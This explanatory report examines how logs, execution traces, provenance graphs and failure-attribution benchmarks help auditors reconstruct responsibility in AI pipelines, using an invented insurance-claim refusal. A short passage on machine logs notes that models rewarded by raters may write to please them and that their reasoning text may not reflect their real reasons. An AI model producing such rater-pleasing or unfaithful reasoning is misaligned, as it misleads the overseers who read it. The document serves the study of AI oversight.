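The paper also distinguishes three problems with evidence. When evidence is missing, such as an approval record, the reviewer knows what to look for and can try to recover it or express less confidence. When evidence is ambiguous, such as a log showing that the employee opened the file but not whether they read it, the reviewer should examine it further or record the disagreement openly. The most serious problem is structurally unreadable evidence, where the reviewer has plenty of material but no stable way to assemble it into one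 case, or even to say what kind of fact would settle the matter. For such evidence, Tallam recommends blocking the action, narrowing permissions or sending the case to a fuller review.

The boundary between missing and unreadable evidence is less clear than Tallam suggests. Suppose the insurer's summaries and scores carried different identification numbers, and the only employee who knew how to match them had left. The files might look structurally unreadable, but a reviewer could still tell that the missing item was a table matching the numbers. In some cases, evidence may seem unreadable only because a record linking the files is missing.

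*The Khipu Problem* is a conceptual argument with no experiments. Tallam doesn't measure how often records become unreadable or test whether the eight parts would help, and several of the recommended mechanisms come from Tallam's other manuscripts. Researchers could test the idea fairly easily by giving outsiders two versions of the same record, one with the eight parts and one without, and comparing how well they reconstruct the events. Until then, the list is best treated as a plausible set of things to save.

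### Five questions to ask of a record

The ethnographic studies and Tallam's paper suggest five questions for judging any record of a pipeline.

1. Does the record show coordination between parts, or only each part's acts? An auditor needs to see what each step received and relied on as well as what it produced. Otherwise the auditor has to guess from the timing, as someone would with the Underground's separate logs.
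2. Does it separate what was used from what was merely available? A document in a model's input was available to the model, but it may not have affected the output. The record may also omit documents that a step could have consulted and didn't.
3. Who wrote it, and for whom? Garfinkel's clinicians and Heath and Luff's doctors wrote for colleagues while aware that others might judge them. An auditor should ask what the writer wanted the reader to do or believe.
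4. Can an outsider read it? A good test is whether somebody who never worked with the system can explain the outcome without telephoning someone who did.
5. Can it represent a decision that formed gradually or had no single point? The navigation team's new division of labour appeared only as a pattern across many rounds. A form with one box for the decision-maker would force an investigator to put a name in it anyway.

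Tallam's eight parts work well for the first two questions and were designed with the fourth in mind, but they work less well for the fifth. They cover a single episode, and the insurer set the 0.60 threshold before the policyholder filed the claim. The runtime lineage entry could include the threshold's value, but it would not explain how the insurer chose it.

The third and fourth questions can also conflict. The doctors avoided stating their doubts plainly, partly because outsiders might read the official record. If an insurer tells its employees that a regulator will read their comments, the comments will probably become easier for an outsider to follow but may also become less candid.

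### Are machine logs different?

Engineers may object that these studies are about people who keep records by hand, whereas software logs events automatically. They are partly right. People may leave a field blank because they are busy or afraid of blame, but programs don't have those motives. Storage is also cheap, so Garfinkel's point about the cost of record-keeping matters less. With machine logs, investigators can answer many questions about timing and sequence that they couldn't answer from a clinic folder.

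People decide which events the software logs, how long to keep them and what to call them. A developer who labels a button click "review completed" decides in advance that every such click counts as a review. Later counts of completed reviews will include these clicks, whether or not the employee reviewed anything.

Models also write a growing share of the record, such as the summary and the letter in the claim. An agent may produce reasoning text, which a model writes before it answers or acts, and developers or monitoring systems may read it. Developers train models partly by rewarding output that people or other models rate highly, so a model's writing can come to suit its raters even without any intent to mislead. Researchers need evidence from inside the model to determine whether reasoning text reports the model's real reasons.

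The most informative fact about the employee's approval is that it took 12 seconds. That figure is good evidence partly because nobody wrote it to impress an auditor. But the insurer can calculate it only if somebody chose to log when the employee opened the case as well as when they approved the refusal.

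## Event logs and execution traces

Ordinary software logs preserve facts like the 12-second approval well. A log is a series of time-stamped entries that a program writes as it runs. A trace groups these entries into operations and shows which operation started which. An auditor of an AI pipeline will usually ask for these records first, because they don't depend on anyone's memory.

### How software records a run

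OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does. In its formats, a trace consists of spans, each of which represents one operation, such as a model call or a search. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing API* describes how a program creates them:

1. The program opens a span, names it and notes the start time.
2. The span receives its own identifier and the identifier of the trace it belongs to.
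3. If another operation started this one, the new span stores that operation's span as its parent. A span without a parent is the root, and each trace has one root.
4. While the operation runs, the program can attach attributes, which are named values such as the model used or the length of its input.
5. The program closes the span, which sets the end time. It must not change the attributes after that.

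Because a span has at most one parent, the spans form a tree. When an operation calls a service on another computer, the program sends the identifiers with the request, so the other computer can add its spans to the same tree. This would help in Nian and colleagues' example of one agent delegating a task to another, because the first agent's span would sit above the second's. But if any system along the way fails to pass the identifiers on, the next one starts a new trace, and the auditor has two unconnected trees.

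OpenTelemetry describes parent and child spans as "causally related", but this means only that the parent operation gave rise to the child operation. The child's output may have had no effect on the final result.

Separate conventions specify how to name model and tool calls and which details to attach, and they are still changing. Boyu Wang of the software company TrueFoundry reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026. On 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.41 added an operation for running a workflow. An auditor comparing an old trace with a recent one therefore needs to know which version each system used.

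### A trace of the insurance claim

Here is what a trace of the invented claim might look like, with shortened identifiers.

| Span | Parent | Name | Start | End | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | none | `invoke_workflow claim_review` | 09:00:00.0 | 09:04:43.0 | |
| 02 | 01 | `chat summary-model` | 09:00:00.1 | 09:00:04.3 | 6,200 tokens in, 240 out |
| 03 | 01 | `execute_tool policy_search` | 09:00:04.4 | 09:00:04.9 | Tool type: datastore |
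| 04 | 01 | `score_claim` | 09:00:05.0 | 09:00:05.1 | Score 0.80, threshold 0.60 |
| 05 | 01 | `chat letter-model` | 09:00:05.2 | 09:00:09.8 | 610 tokens in, 320 out |
| 06 | 01 | `human_approval` | 09:04:31.0 | 09:04:43.0 | Employee number, "approved" |

The trace gives the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes, but omits the summary, the search terms, the policy clause and the letter. Omitting such content is normal. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, developers should not capture instructions, inputs, outputs, or a tool's arguments and results unless the user opts in. An auditor with only this trace could not discover either of the errors behind the refusal.

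Searching for failed operations wouldn't help either. A span's error status typically indicates a technical fault, such as a timeout. The search tool returned an outdated clause without any technical fault, so its span shows no error.

The developer had to invent the names `score_claim` and `human_approval`. The conventions cover generative models and the operations around them, and the operations Wang lists do not include a person's approval. The developer also had to decide when the approval begins. In this trace, the span starts when the employee opens the case. If the developer had started it when the case joined the queue, at about 09:00:10, the span would have lasted more than four and a half minutes, and an auditor could easily have mistaken the wait for a careful review.

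The tree is also flat, with the workflow as the parent of all five steps because it started each of them. The scoring model depended on both the summary and the clause, but its span can have only one parent. OpenTelemetry lets developers record such dependencies as links between spans, in this case from span 04 to spans 02 and 03. An auditor who sees no link cannot tell whether the steps were unrelated or nobody added one.

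### What EU law asks of logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, the logs must help identify risks and significant modifications, and support monitoring by the provider that supplies the system and the deployer that uses it. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider must work out which events are relevant.

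Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Financial institutions, which can include insurers, keep them with the documents that financial services law already requires.

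None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys, they were postponed to 2 August 2028. The high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not claims handling, so the duties may not apply to the invented pipeline at all.

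Six months is a short time to keep a trace that may be needed in a dispute. A policyholder who complains promptly may be in time, but one who goes to court a year later could find that the insurer has lawfully deleted it.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 is meant to explain how to build a suitable logging system. Voting on an earlier draft ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026, according to the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that by June the standard had reached the final-draft stage and a European companion, prEN 18229-1, had reached public enquiry, so neither was final. The European standard matters legally because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act.

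The draft covers three kinds of trigger for a log entry: normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. The table of contents of the German edition, DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), lists software errors, outlying inputs, user requests and their results, suspected attacks and model drift among the triggers. According to VDE, the log must record each error's code, its severity and what the system did next, including any retry or escalation. Entries also need times, component identifiers and, where privacy allows, user identifiers. The draft does not impose a fixed schema.

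Most of these requirements would help little with the claim, because no software failed and no input was unusual. Traceability is more promising. According to VDE's summary, log entries should connect to the system's design decisions, data flows and governance controls. Under a generous reading, this could let an auditor trace the score to a record of who set the threshold at 0.60 and why, but a provider could also read it as requiring little more than a version number.

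### Finding where errors begin

Saved handoffs between steps can help trace errors if someone knows what each step should have produced. Amine Barrak tested this in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025). In each pipeline, a planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answered after seeing the proposal, and a critic reviewed both and gave the final answer.

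Barrak used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude model. He refers to the Claude model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the methods section but as Claude Sonnet 4 in the results. Eight combinations of these models answered 673 questions from three benchmarks: 127 on programming (PythonIO), 283 on logic (LogiQA) and 263 from standardised exams (AGIEval).

Because the questions had known answers, Barrak could mark each stage right or wrong. A later stage "repaired" an error if it replaced a wrong answer with the correct one, and did "harm" if it did the reverse. When the final answer was wrong, the rule for finding the origin worked as follows:

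- If the executor was right and the critic wrong, the error began with the critic.
- If the planner was right and both later stages were wrong, it began with the executor.
- If all three were wrong, it began with the planner.

Planners made errors at very different rates, depending on the model and the benchmark.

| Model as planner | AGIEval | PythonIO | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.35% | 0.79% | 15.19% |
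| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.43% | 3.94% | 22.03% |
| GPT-4o | 40.49% | 11.02% | 28.62% |

Barrak concludes that the vast majority of unrepaired failures began with the planner. But executors and critics must have repaired at least 200 planning errors, because planners were wrong in 901 of the 5,384 runs and the accuracy figures imply that just under 700 final answers were wrong. The mix of models seems to have mattered. When GPT-4o filled all three roles on LogiQA, 28.62% of final answers were wrong, the same as its average error rate as planner. With Claude as executor and Gemini as critic, the figure fell to 19.43%. Claude had the highest repair rate of any executor, at 10.01%, and did harm in only 0.25% of cases.

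The rule is clear, but it assumes what caused the error. When all three stages are wrong, it attributes the error to the planner, even if the executor would have made the same mistake without seeing the plan. The saved answers don't show whether the executor failed because of the plan or because the question was too hard for it.

Barrak also compared these pipelines with simpler pipelines that passed on only the question and the current answer. Structured handoffs raised accuracy in most combinations, by as much as 36 percentage points when Claude filled every role on PythonIO. The structured version also changed what later stages received, so the gains can't be attributed to the record-keeping itself.

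The same approach would probably blame the claim's refusal on the model that wrote the summary, since it made the first error and no later step corrected it. But correcting the summary alone would not have prevented the refusal. The search tool also made a new error, whereas Barrak's stages all attempted the same question. A more basic problem for an insurer is that real claims don't come with an answer key for every step. Barrak acknowledges this and suggests substitutes, such as unit tests or a separate model that checks the work.

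### When the log names the wrong person

The UK Post Office's Horizon scandal involved accounting software, not AI, but it shows how badly a log can mislead people about who acted. The Post Office introduced Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied and maintained, in its branches from 1999. Sub-postmasters, who ran branches under contract, often had to make up shortfalls in the accounts. The Post Office demanded money from many of them and prosecuted hundreds for offences such as theft and false accounting, using Horizon's figures as evidence.

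In December 2019, in the High Court's Horizon Issues judgment in *Bates v Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete a branch's transaction data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge or consent. The Post Office had denied this for years. In the original version of Horizon, Fujitsu staff could insert a transaction through the branch's own counter, so that it looked as if the sub-postmaster had made it.

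An entry in the branch's record showed the time, the counter and, apparently, the person who made it. The person could be wrong even when the time and counter were right. Fujitsu logged its most privileged users, but for years those logs recorded when people logged on and off but not what they did in between. The sub-postmasters had the strongest reason to check, but they had much less access to the underlying data than the Post Office.

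The judge found that software bugs had also caused shortfalls. In those cases, it was a mistake to ask who took the money, because there might have been no money missing.

An identity in a log is therefore evidence about an account or a machine, and about a person only if nobody else could have used that account or machine. AI traces can have a milder version of this problem. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* warn that the recorded provider may differ from the company whose model ran, because one company's software can pass requests to another's model. The problem is more serious when agents act under an employee's credentials. In the claim, the employee number in span 06 shows whose account approved the refusal, but the auditor would need other evidence to establish who was using it.

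### Influence, authority and coordination

Traces are most reliable for showing the order and timing of steps and which component ran each one. Order alone can rule out some explanations. For example, the letter-writing model started after the scoring model had finished, so the letter cannot have affected the score. Engineers already use this reasoning to find slow or broken services, and it works just as well on AI pipelines.

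The order of events is much weaker evidence of influence. Even if the trace recorded every input, it would contain only one of the claim's four possible scores. An auditor would have to rerun the scoring model with different inputs to learn how the superseded clause affected the score.

It is even harder to see what information a step could have used but didn't, because a trace has spans only for the searches that ran. In the claim, an auditor could infer from the absence of a span that the scoring model never consulted the original file, but only after establishing that the developer had set up every file access to produce one. Wang points out that a gateway, a shared service through which a company routes its model calls, records only the traffic that passes through it and so misses an agent's local work.

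A trace is a poor source of evidence about who had authority over a decision unless someone designs it to record that. The attribute "threshold 0.60" doesn't identify who chose the value, and "approved" doesn't establish that the employee was free to say no. The insurer could log each change to the threshold with a name and a reason. This would connect data to responsible people, as provenance records do, but a standard trace of one claim would not include it.

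An execution trace shows part of how agents coordinate. Its tree shows which agent called which, and recorded messages show what each one passed on. The error of the four agents that searched for a nonexistent contact list is harder to trace, because an empty file in a shared folder helped to mislead them. One span might record an agent creating the file, and others, perhaps days later, might record agents opening it. These spans may not be linked as parent and child, so the auditor would have to search for the file's name to connect them. Jarmak (2026) similarly notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that monitoring can record the failures of individual components but miss failures at the boundaries between them.

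Many of these gaps exist because engineers mostly write traces for other engineers, who want to know why a request was slow, what it cost or where it crashed. Token counts help answer those questions but are almost useless to a policyholder. An outsider would also struggle to interpret a name like `score_claim`, because its meaning depends on what the insurer's developers intended.

Traces can help locate decisions that form gradually. If employees had come to approve refusals faster over two years, no single trace would reveal it, but the approval spans from thousands of claims would show the change fairly precisely. The spans would not explain why it happened, and the insurer would need to have kept them for the full two years. With only six months of logs, an auditor might see a steady run of 12-second approvals and assume that employees had always worked that way.

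### The cost of recording more

The simplest approach is to record every input and output in full. OpenTelemetry advises caution because of storage costs, legal requirements, and the need for separate access controls on operational data and users' data.

For a fixed workflow like the claim, storage is a minor problem, since the text of one claim is small. For an agent, it can grow quickly. An agent usually sends the model the whole conversation so far at every step. If each step adds *k* tokens and the log stores the full input each time, then after *n* steps it contains

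*k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens.

If an agent takes 200 steps and adds 1,000 tokens at each, the conversation reaches 200,000 tokens, and a log that records the full input at every step reaches about 20 million. Storing each message once and referring to it afterwards avoids most of the duplication, but the auditor then has to reassemble what the model received at each step.

Many companies limit the volume by keeping only a sample of traces. In OpenTelemetry, a sampler that makes its decision as a span opens can use only the information available then. When the claim arrives, nobody knows that it will be refused, so a sampler that keeps one trace in a hundred would probably discard this one. The insurer could instead hold each trace until the outcome is known and keep all the refusals. This seems clearly better for a pipeline that affects people's rights, although it would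 make refusals harder to compare with approvals.

Privacy is the harder problem. A claim file may contain medical details or bank statements, and full logging copies them into a monitoring system that engineers may be able to search freely. OpenTelemetry recommends that companies with sensitive data store the content separately, with its own access controls, and put only a reference to it in the trace. This is sensible, but the content and the trace can be kept for different lengths of time. If the insurer deletes the content after six months and keeps the trace for five years, an auditor in the fourth year will find a reference to a summary that no longer exists and can't check whether it omitted a date.

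## Provenance graphs

A trace shows which operation started which. To find out where an output came from, an auditor can use a provenance graph, which links each piece of data to the activity that produced it, that activity's inputs, and the parties responsible. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a widely adopted model for these graphs, in 2013.

W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) introduces the model with the example of Betty, a blogger who sees what looks like an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She retrieves the chart's provenance and traces it to a government dataset and to Derek, who compiled the chart on behalf of Chart Generators Inc. An auditor investigating the refused insurance claim would want to trace the refusal in much the same way.

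### The W3C model

The model, which W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines in full, has three kinds of node. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a score. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears "some form of responsibility" for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity.

In PROV, "agent" is a much broader term than "AI agent" and covers people, organisations, software and even inanimate objects. The employee and the search tool in the claim are both PROV agents, although neither is an AI agent. The label alone doesn't make either of them answerable for an outcome.

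To build a graph of the claim, start with the claim file, which is an entity. The first activity, summarising, has a `used` link to the file. The summary is a second entity, with a `wasGeneratedBy` link to the activity. A `wasAssociatedWith` link connects the activity to the summarising model, which is a PROV agent, and an `actedOnBehalfOf` link connects the model to the insurer. Finally, a `wasDerivedFrom` link connects the summary to the file. In W3C's notation, the links look like this:

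```
used(summarise, claim_file)
wasGeneratedBy(summary, summarise)
wasAssociatedWith(summarise, summary_model)
actedOnBehalfOf(summary_model, insurer, summarise)
wasDerivedFrom(summary, claim_file)
```

The other four steps follow the same pattern.

| Activity | Entities used | Entity generated | PROV agent | On behalf of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | Claim file | Summary | Summarising model | Insurer |
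| Search | Policy database | Clause | Search tool | Insurer |
| Score | Summary, clause, threshold | Score | Scoring model | Insurer |
| Draft | Summary, clause, score | Letter | Letter-writing model | Insurer |
| Approve | Letter | Refusal | Employee | Insurer |

In the provenance graph, the threshold is an entity, so it can have its own history. The insurer could add an activity for setting the threshold, which might have happened two years earlier, and link it to the manager who chose 0.60 and the report the manager relied on. In the trace, the threshold was only a number attached to the scoring step.

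### What did the refusal derive from?

The simplest way to answer this is to follow the `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` links backwards from the refusal. The approval step produced the refusal and used the letter. The drafting step produced the letter and used the summary, the clause and the score. Further links lead to the threshold, the claim file and the policy database. The query therefore returns every other entity in the graph.

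These are only things the refusal might have derived from. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and produced the painting, but people would not normally say that the painting derived from that paint. Derivation requires some influence, and W3C does not specify how to establish it.

Following only the `wasDerivedFrom` links is safer, but a chain of them can still mislead. Suppose the letter takes the policyholder's name from the summary, and the summary takes its description of the damage from a surveyor's report. The links then connect the letter to the report, even though the letter may contain nothing from it. Paul Groth explained in a mailing-list reply in January 2013 that W3C's working group could not agree on whether derivation carries through such chains. The group therefore left the rule out and invited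 users who needed it to define their own.

This weakness hides the first error in the claim. The graph has an unbroken path from the claim file, which contains the date, to the refusal, but the first step dropped the date. An auditor could easily conclude that the pipeline had considered the whole file. If the developer had made the date a separate entity, the graph could show that the summary did not derive from it, but the developer would have needed to know in advance that the date would matter.

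A graph could be more useful for the second error. PROV lets an insurer record when an entity expired, and by definition every use of an entity comes before that point. If the insurer had recorded when it replaced the clause, an auditor could find the clause by searching for entities that were used after they expired. A query in the other direction would then find every other refusal that relied on the clause, including refusals to policyholders who never complained.

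### On whose behalf did each step happen?

The answer is the insurer for all five activities. This settles what Reid and colleagues call principal attribution, though it was probably already clear.

A more detailed graph might link the employee to a claims manager, the manager to a department and the department to the insurer. W3C describes a similar chain from a student through a supervisor and a department chair to a university. Everyone in the chain is responsible in some way, but the links don't specify who bears responsibility "and to what degree".

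The query is more useful when one AI agent delegates to another. In Nian and colleagues' example, an `actedOnBehalfOf` link from Agent B to Agent A would show where B's task came from, information the log omitted. But somebody has to add that link, and the parties may disagree about where it should point. If an outside company ran the scoring model, the insurer and that company might each link the model to the other.

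### Input and influence

Software can record `used` links automatically because it can detect what goes into each step. But a `used` link shows only that a text was in the model's input, not that it affected the output. W3C's companion document on constraints likewise allows the inference that the entity influenced the activity, but not that it influenced what the activity produced.

The gap matters more as the number of inputs grows. If a model receives fifty documents and bases its answer on one, the graph has fifty equal links. A developer could add a `wasDerivedFrom` link from the answer to every document, but this would make the graph look more informative without adding evidence. The developer could instead ask the model which documents it relied on and link only those, but the links would then record the model's own account, which might be wrong.

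Derivation links, even if accurate, would show that the score derived from both the summary and the clause, but not that either error alone was enough for the claim to be refused.

### Decision provenance and reviewability

The idea of using provenance to locate decisions predates today's AI agents. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) considers sensors, predictive models and online services that feed data to one another, often under different owners. A faulty sensor could cause serious disruption elsewhere, and the connection might be hard to see. The paper proposes recording the chain of data that led to each decision, along with the decision's later effects. The record would include choices people made while designing the system, such as the threshold used for the claim.

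Singh and colleagues distinguish two ways of capturing provenance. With disclosed provenance, developers write code to record particular events, so the record omits whatever they didn't think to include. With observed provenance, the operating system or platform records data flows regardless of how the applications were written. This misses less but can produce an enormous and complicated record. Neither method can detect what an employee was thinking, so the researchers expect that somebody would have to enter it by hand.

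Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, extended the idea from data to the organisation around it. Their model is English administrative law, under which courts reviewing a public body's decision mostly ask whether the process was proper, not whether the outcome was right. For example, an official must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and may take advice but not hand the decision over entirely. Cobbe and colleagues borrow the law's broad view of decision-making as a process that begins before the decision and continues through its consequences, but they don't want to impose the legal standards on private companies.

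They call a process reviewable if its records allow this kind of examination at four stages: commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) makes a similar case for reviewability, which includes decision provenance. For the claim, reviewable records would cover why the insurer wanted the pipeline, who supplied the scoring model, and whether anyone checked how carefully employees read the refusals. Much of this would be in minutes and contracts, which a graph can refer to but not replace.

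Cobbe and colleagues also warn that an incomplete record can mislead people about where a problem lies. If a graph starts when the claim arrives, an auditor will tend to look for the fault after that point. But they don't recommend recording everything, because too much information can hide what matters. They want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate, and comprehensible to their users. These aims are sensible, although an insurer may not know what is relevant until someone complains.

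### PROV-AGENT

Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, adapted W3C's model to AI agents. Some agent software already saves prompts and responses, but usually apart from the records of the surrounding workflow. PROV-AGENT puts both in one graph:

- An AI agent is a type of PROV agent.
- Each run of a tool is an activity associated with that agent.
- Each call to a model is also an activity. It uses a prompt and a particular model, with its provider and settings, and it generates a response.
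- If a tool run depended on a model call, a `wasInformedBy` link connects them.

Souza and colleagues built this into Flowcept, an open-source system for recording provenance. A developer adds a one-line marker above the code for each tool, and Flowcept records the tool's inputs and outputs each time the tool runs. The developer also routes model calls through a wrapper, which saves the prompt, response and model settings. A tool without the marker or a call outside the wrapper could leave a gap in the record. The first version recorded only the agent's name and identifier, although the design allows for other details, such as the versions of the agent's tools.

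In the insurance claim, this would preserve the summarising model's prompt and response, so an auditor could compare them and notice the missing date. The standard trace made that impossible.

The PROV-AGENT paper uses metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as its example. The printer builds a part layer by layer while sensors collect data. A physics model predicts the effects of different choices for the next layer, another program scores the choices, and the agent prompts GPT-4o to pick one. Each choice becomes part of the input for the next, so one mistake could affect many later layers. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the example queries used a workflow that imitated the planned one.

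One of these five queries retrieved the prompt and response behind a surprising choice, and another traced bad data back to its origin and forward to the results it reached. Souza and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. It shows that the graph can represent such questions, but they did not report how often the queries found the true source of an error, how much the recording slowed the workflow, or whether engineers did better with the graph than with ordinary logs.

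Some of the queries also leave out the hard part. The query about a surprising choice works only if someone has already spotted the hallucination. The query about how a choice influenced later work follows `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` links, so it returns everything the choice could have affected, whether or not it did.

### Recording a choice as a decision

In *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, a review from September 2026, Alnasir asks for more explicit records of models' choices, because a record showing that task B followed task A does not explain why the system chose B over C. When a model's output determines what happens next, Alnasir wants the record to connect the model's version and state, its input, the decision rule, the resulting action and the consequence. The record may also need the model's measure of uncertainty, if it gives one.

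Alnasir considers PROV-AGENT a step in this direction but too narrow. It is mainly for agents built on large general-purpose models, but many models that guide scientific work are classifiers or numerical models with no prompts to save. In drug discovery, for example, a model may filter out candidate compounds before compute-intensive simulations. Researchers who want to know why a compound is missing from the shortlist need to know which model rejected it and at what threshold.

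The claim's scoring model does a similar job. Its entry would record that a particular version of the model scored this summary and clause at 0.80, that the rule was to refuse at 0.60 or above, and that the pipeline therefore drafted a refusal, which an employee approved. An outsider would find this much easier to follow than a set of `used` links.

However, somebody has to choose which steps count as decisions. If the developer creates an entry for the score but not for the approval, an auditor who searches for decisions will find the score and may overlook the approval. There would probably be no entry for the step where the summarising model omitted the date, because the model wasn't choosing between next steps. The format would therefore bias auditors towards concluding that the insurer refused the claim at the scoring step, before they had looked at the evidence.

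Alnasir's proposal is a list of requirements and has not been tried out. The review leaves open how to record a decision by a model whose output varies from run to run, and whether a retrained model is a new component or a new state of the old one.

### The five questions

Provenance graphs are most useful for the first of the five questions, which concerns coordination. For example, an empty file misled four AI agents about a contact list. In a provenance graph, every operation on that file would link to the same entity, so an auditor could start from the file and find every agent that had opened it. This would work only if the shared file system recorded each opening, which observed provenance could do.

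On the second question, a graph can easily fail to distinguish what a step used from what was merely available to it. This problem applies to the employee's approval as well as to a model's input. If the screen displayed the claim file beside the letter, the developer would have to decide whether to record that the approval "used" the file. A link would suggest the employee had consulted it, which is doubtful after 12 seconds. Without a link, an auditor might not realise the file was available.

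W3C anticipated the third question, about who wrote the record and for whom. A set of provenance statements can form a named bundle, which is itself an entity and so can have its own provenance. In W3C's example, one of its own documents has one bundle from an author's point of view and another from the organisation's. For the claim, software might produce one bundle during the run, and the claims department might produce another after the policyholder complained. The graph could show who produced each bundle and when, and an auditor would have good reason to treat the second with more caution.

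Bundles show disagreements but don't resolve them. Someone has to assert where a bundle came from, and that person may have an interest in the answer. Singh and colleagues note that companies have mixed incentives, because provenance records can expose them to serious consequences but can also help to clear them. In the Horizon case, a graph built from the branch accounts would have linked some of Fujitsu's transactions to the sub-postmasters. A bundle could have accurately attributed that graph to Horizon, but this would have helped only people who already doubted Horizon.

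W3C's shared vocabulary helps an outsider, the subject of the fourth question, because `used` means the same thing in every company's graph. But real graphs quickly become too large to read. Singh and colleagues suggest different views for different readers, such as a plain list of the organisations involved. Flowcept has a chat window that accepts questions in ordinary language, but an auditor who relies on it should check the answers against the graph.

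The fifth question is about decisions that formed gradually or weren't made at any single point. A graph doesn't require a single decision-maker, and it can include events from long before the claim. However, each link describes something that happened between particular things. If employees gradually stopped reading the files, no link would represent the change, and an auditor would have to compare many graphs to find it, as with traces.

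### Narrowing the search

A provenance graph can help an auditor without proving what caused an outcome. Singh and colleagues expect auditors to use the graph to find the components that may be involved, then "narrow their focus" and investigate those in detail. An auditor might then replay part of the run or examine how the model was built.

This is a good reason to keep such graphs, although the benefit depends on the pipeline's size. In the claim, the first query returned everything, so it didn't narrow the search. In a system with thousands of steps, perhaps only forty would be upstream of the disputed result, and an auditor could reasonably start with those.

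Narrowing the search to upstream nodes can exclude the real cause if the graph is missing a link. For example, if a manager had told employees aloud that morning to clear the queue by noon, the instruction would probably not be in the graph, and an auditor who examined only the upstream nodes would never ask about it.

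## Naming the decisive step by reading the transcript

Traces and provenance graphs help an auditor decide where to look, but someone still has to judge which step was at fault. The obvious way is to read the transcript, the ordered text of the run, and name the agent and step responsible. Researchers call this task failure attribution. It takes people a long time, so most research tests whether language models can do it.

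Researchers need a definition of the decisive step to mark an answer right or wrong, and two of the main benchmarks define it differently.

### Two definitions of the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a benchmark called Who&When, along with the definition that most later work follows. Take a run τ and let Z(τ) be 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. Replace a mistaken step *t* with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged, and call the new run τₜ. Step *t* is a decisive error if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0. A run can contain several decisive errors, and the earliest one counts:

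decisive step = min { *t* : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0 }

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the point at which the run became hopeless. In their benchmark, TraceElephant, the decisive step is the earliest one after which no feasible continuation succeeds:

decisive step = min { *t* : every feasible continuation of steps 1 to *t* fails }

The definitions often agree. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file that the task needs, correcting that step would have saved the run, and nothing done afterwards could. They disagree when a later step should have caught the mistake. For example, an agent might state a false fact at step 3, and a checking agent might miss it at step 5. Correcting step 3 alone would have saved the run, so the decisive step in Who&When is step 3. In TraceElephant it is step 5, because the run was still recoverable until the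 check failed. When a later component has the job of catching an error, Chen and colleagues explicitly attribute the failure to the point where that component failed to catch it. Engineers might therefore repair the first agent or the checker, depending on which benchmark's definition their auditor uses.

Other definitions assume more. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest step that introduces the error responsible for the failure, which assumes that a single error was responsible.

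### Applying the definitions to the insurance claim

Either error in the invented claim is enough for a refusal, so correcting the summary or the policy clause alone would have left the score above the 0.60 threshold. The scoring model and the letter-writing model made no mistakes, given what they received. The employee would have caught the errors by reading carefully, so the employee's approval is the decisive step under the Who&When definition. If the auditor counts only software steps, there is no decisive step.

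This assumes that the later steps run again with the corrected input, whereas Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that correcting the summary would also correct the search, so the score would fall to 0.54 and the summary would be decisive. But then the first mistake in almost any run would be decisive, because every later step would be assumed correct. Changing one step and rerunning the later ones is a more informative test.

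Under the TraceElephant definition, the decisive step depends on what the employee might feasibly have done. If the employee might have read the file, the claim was recoverable until the approval, so the approval is decisive. If the employee approves everything, the refusal became inevitable when the summary omitted the date, because even a correct clause would have left the score at 0.68.

| Definition | Assumption | Decisive step |
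|---|---|---|
| One correction prevents the refusal | Human steps count | Approval |
| One correction prevents the refusal | Only software steps count | None |
| The refusal becomes inevitable | The employee might read the file | Approval |
| The refusal becomes inevitable | The employee approves everything | Summary |
| The refusal becomes inevitable | The employee approves everything, and the search runs before the summary | Search |

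The last row is troubling because the blame depends on the order of two independent steps. A developer could swap the summary and the search without changing either error, and the blame would move to the search tool.

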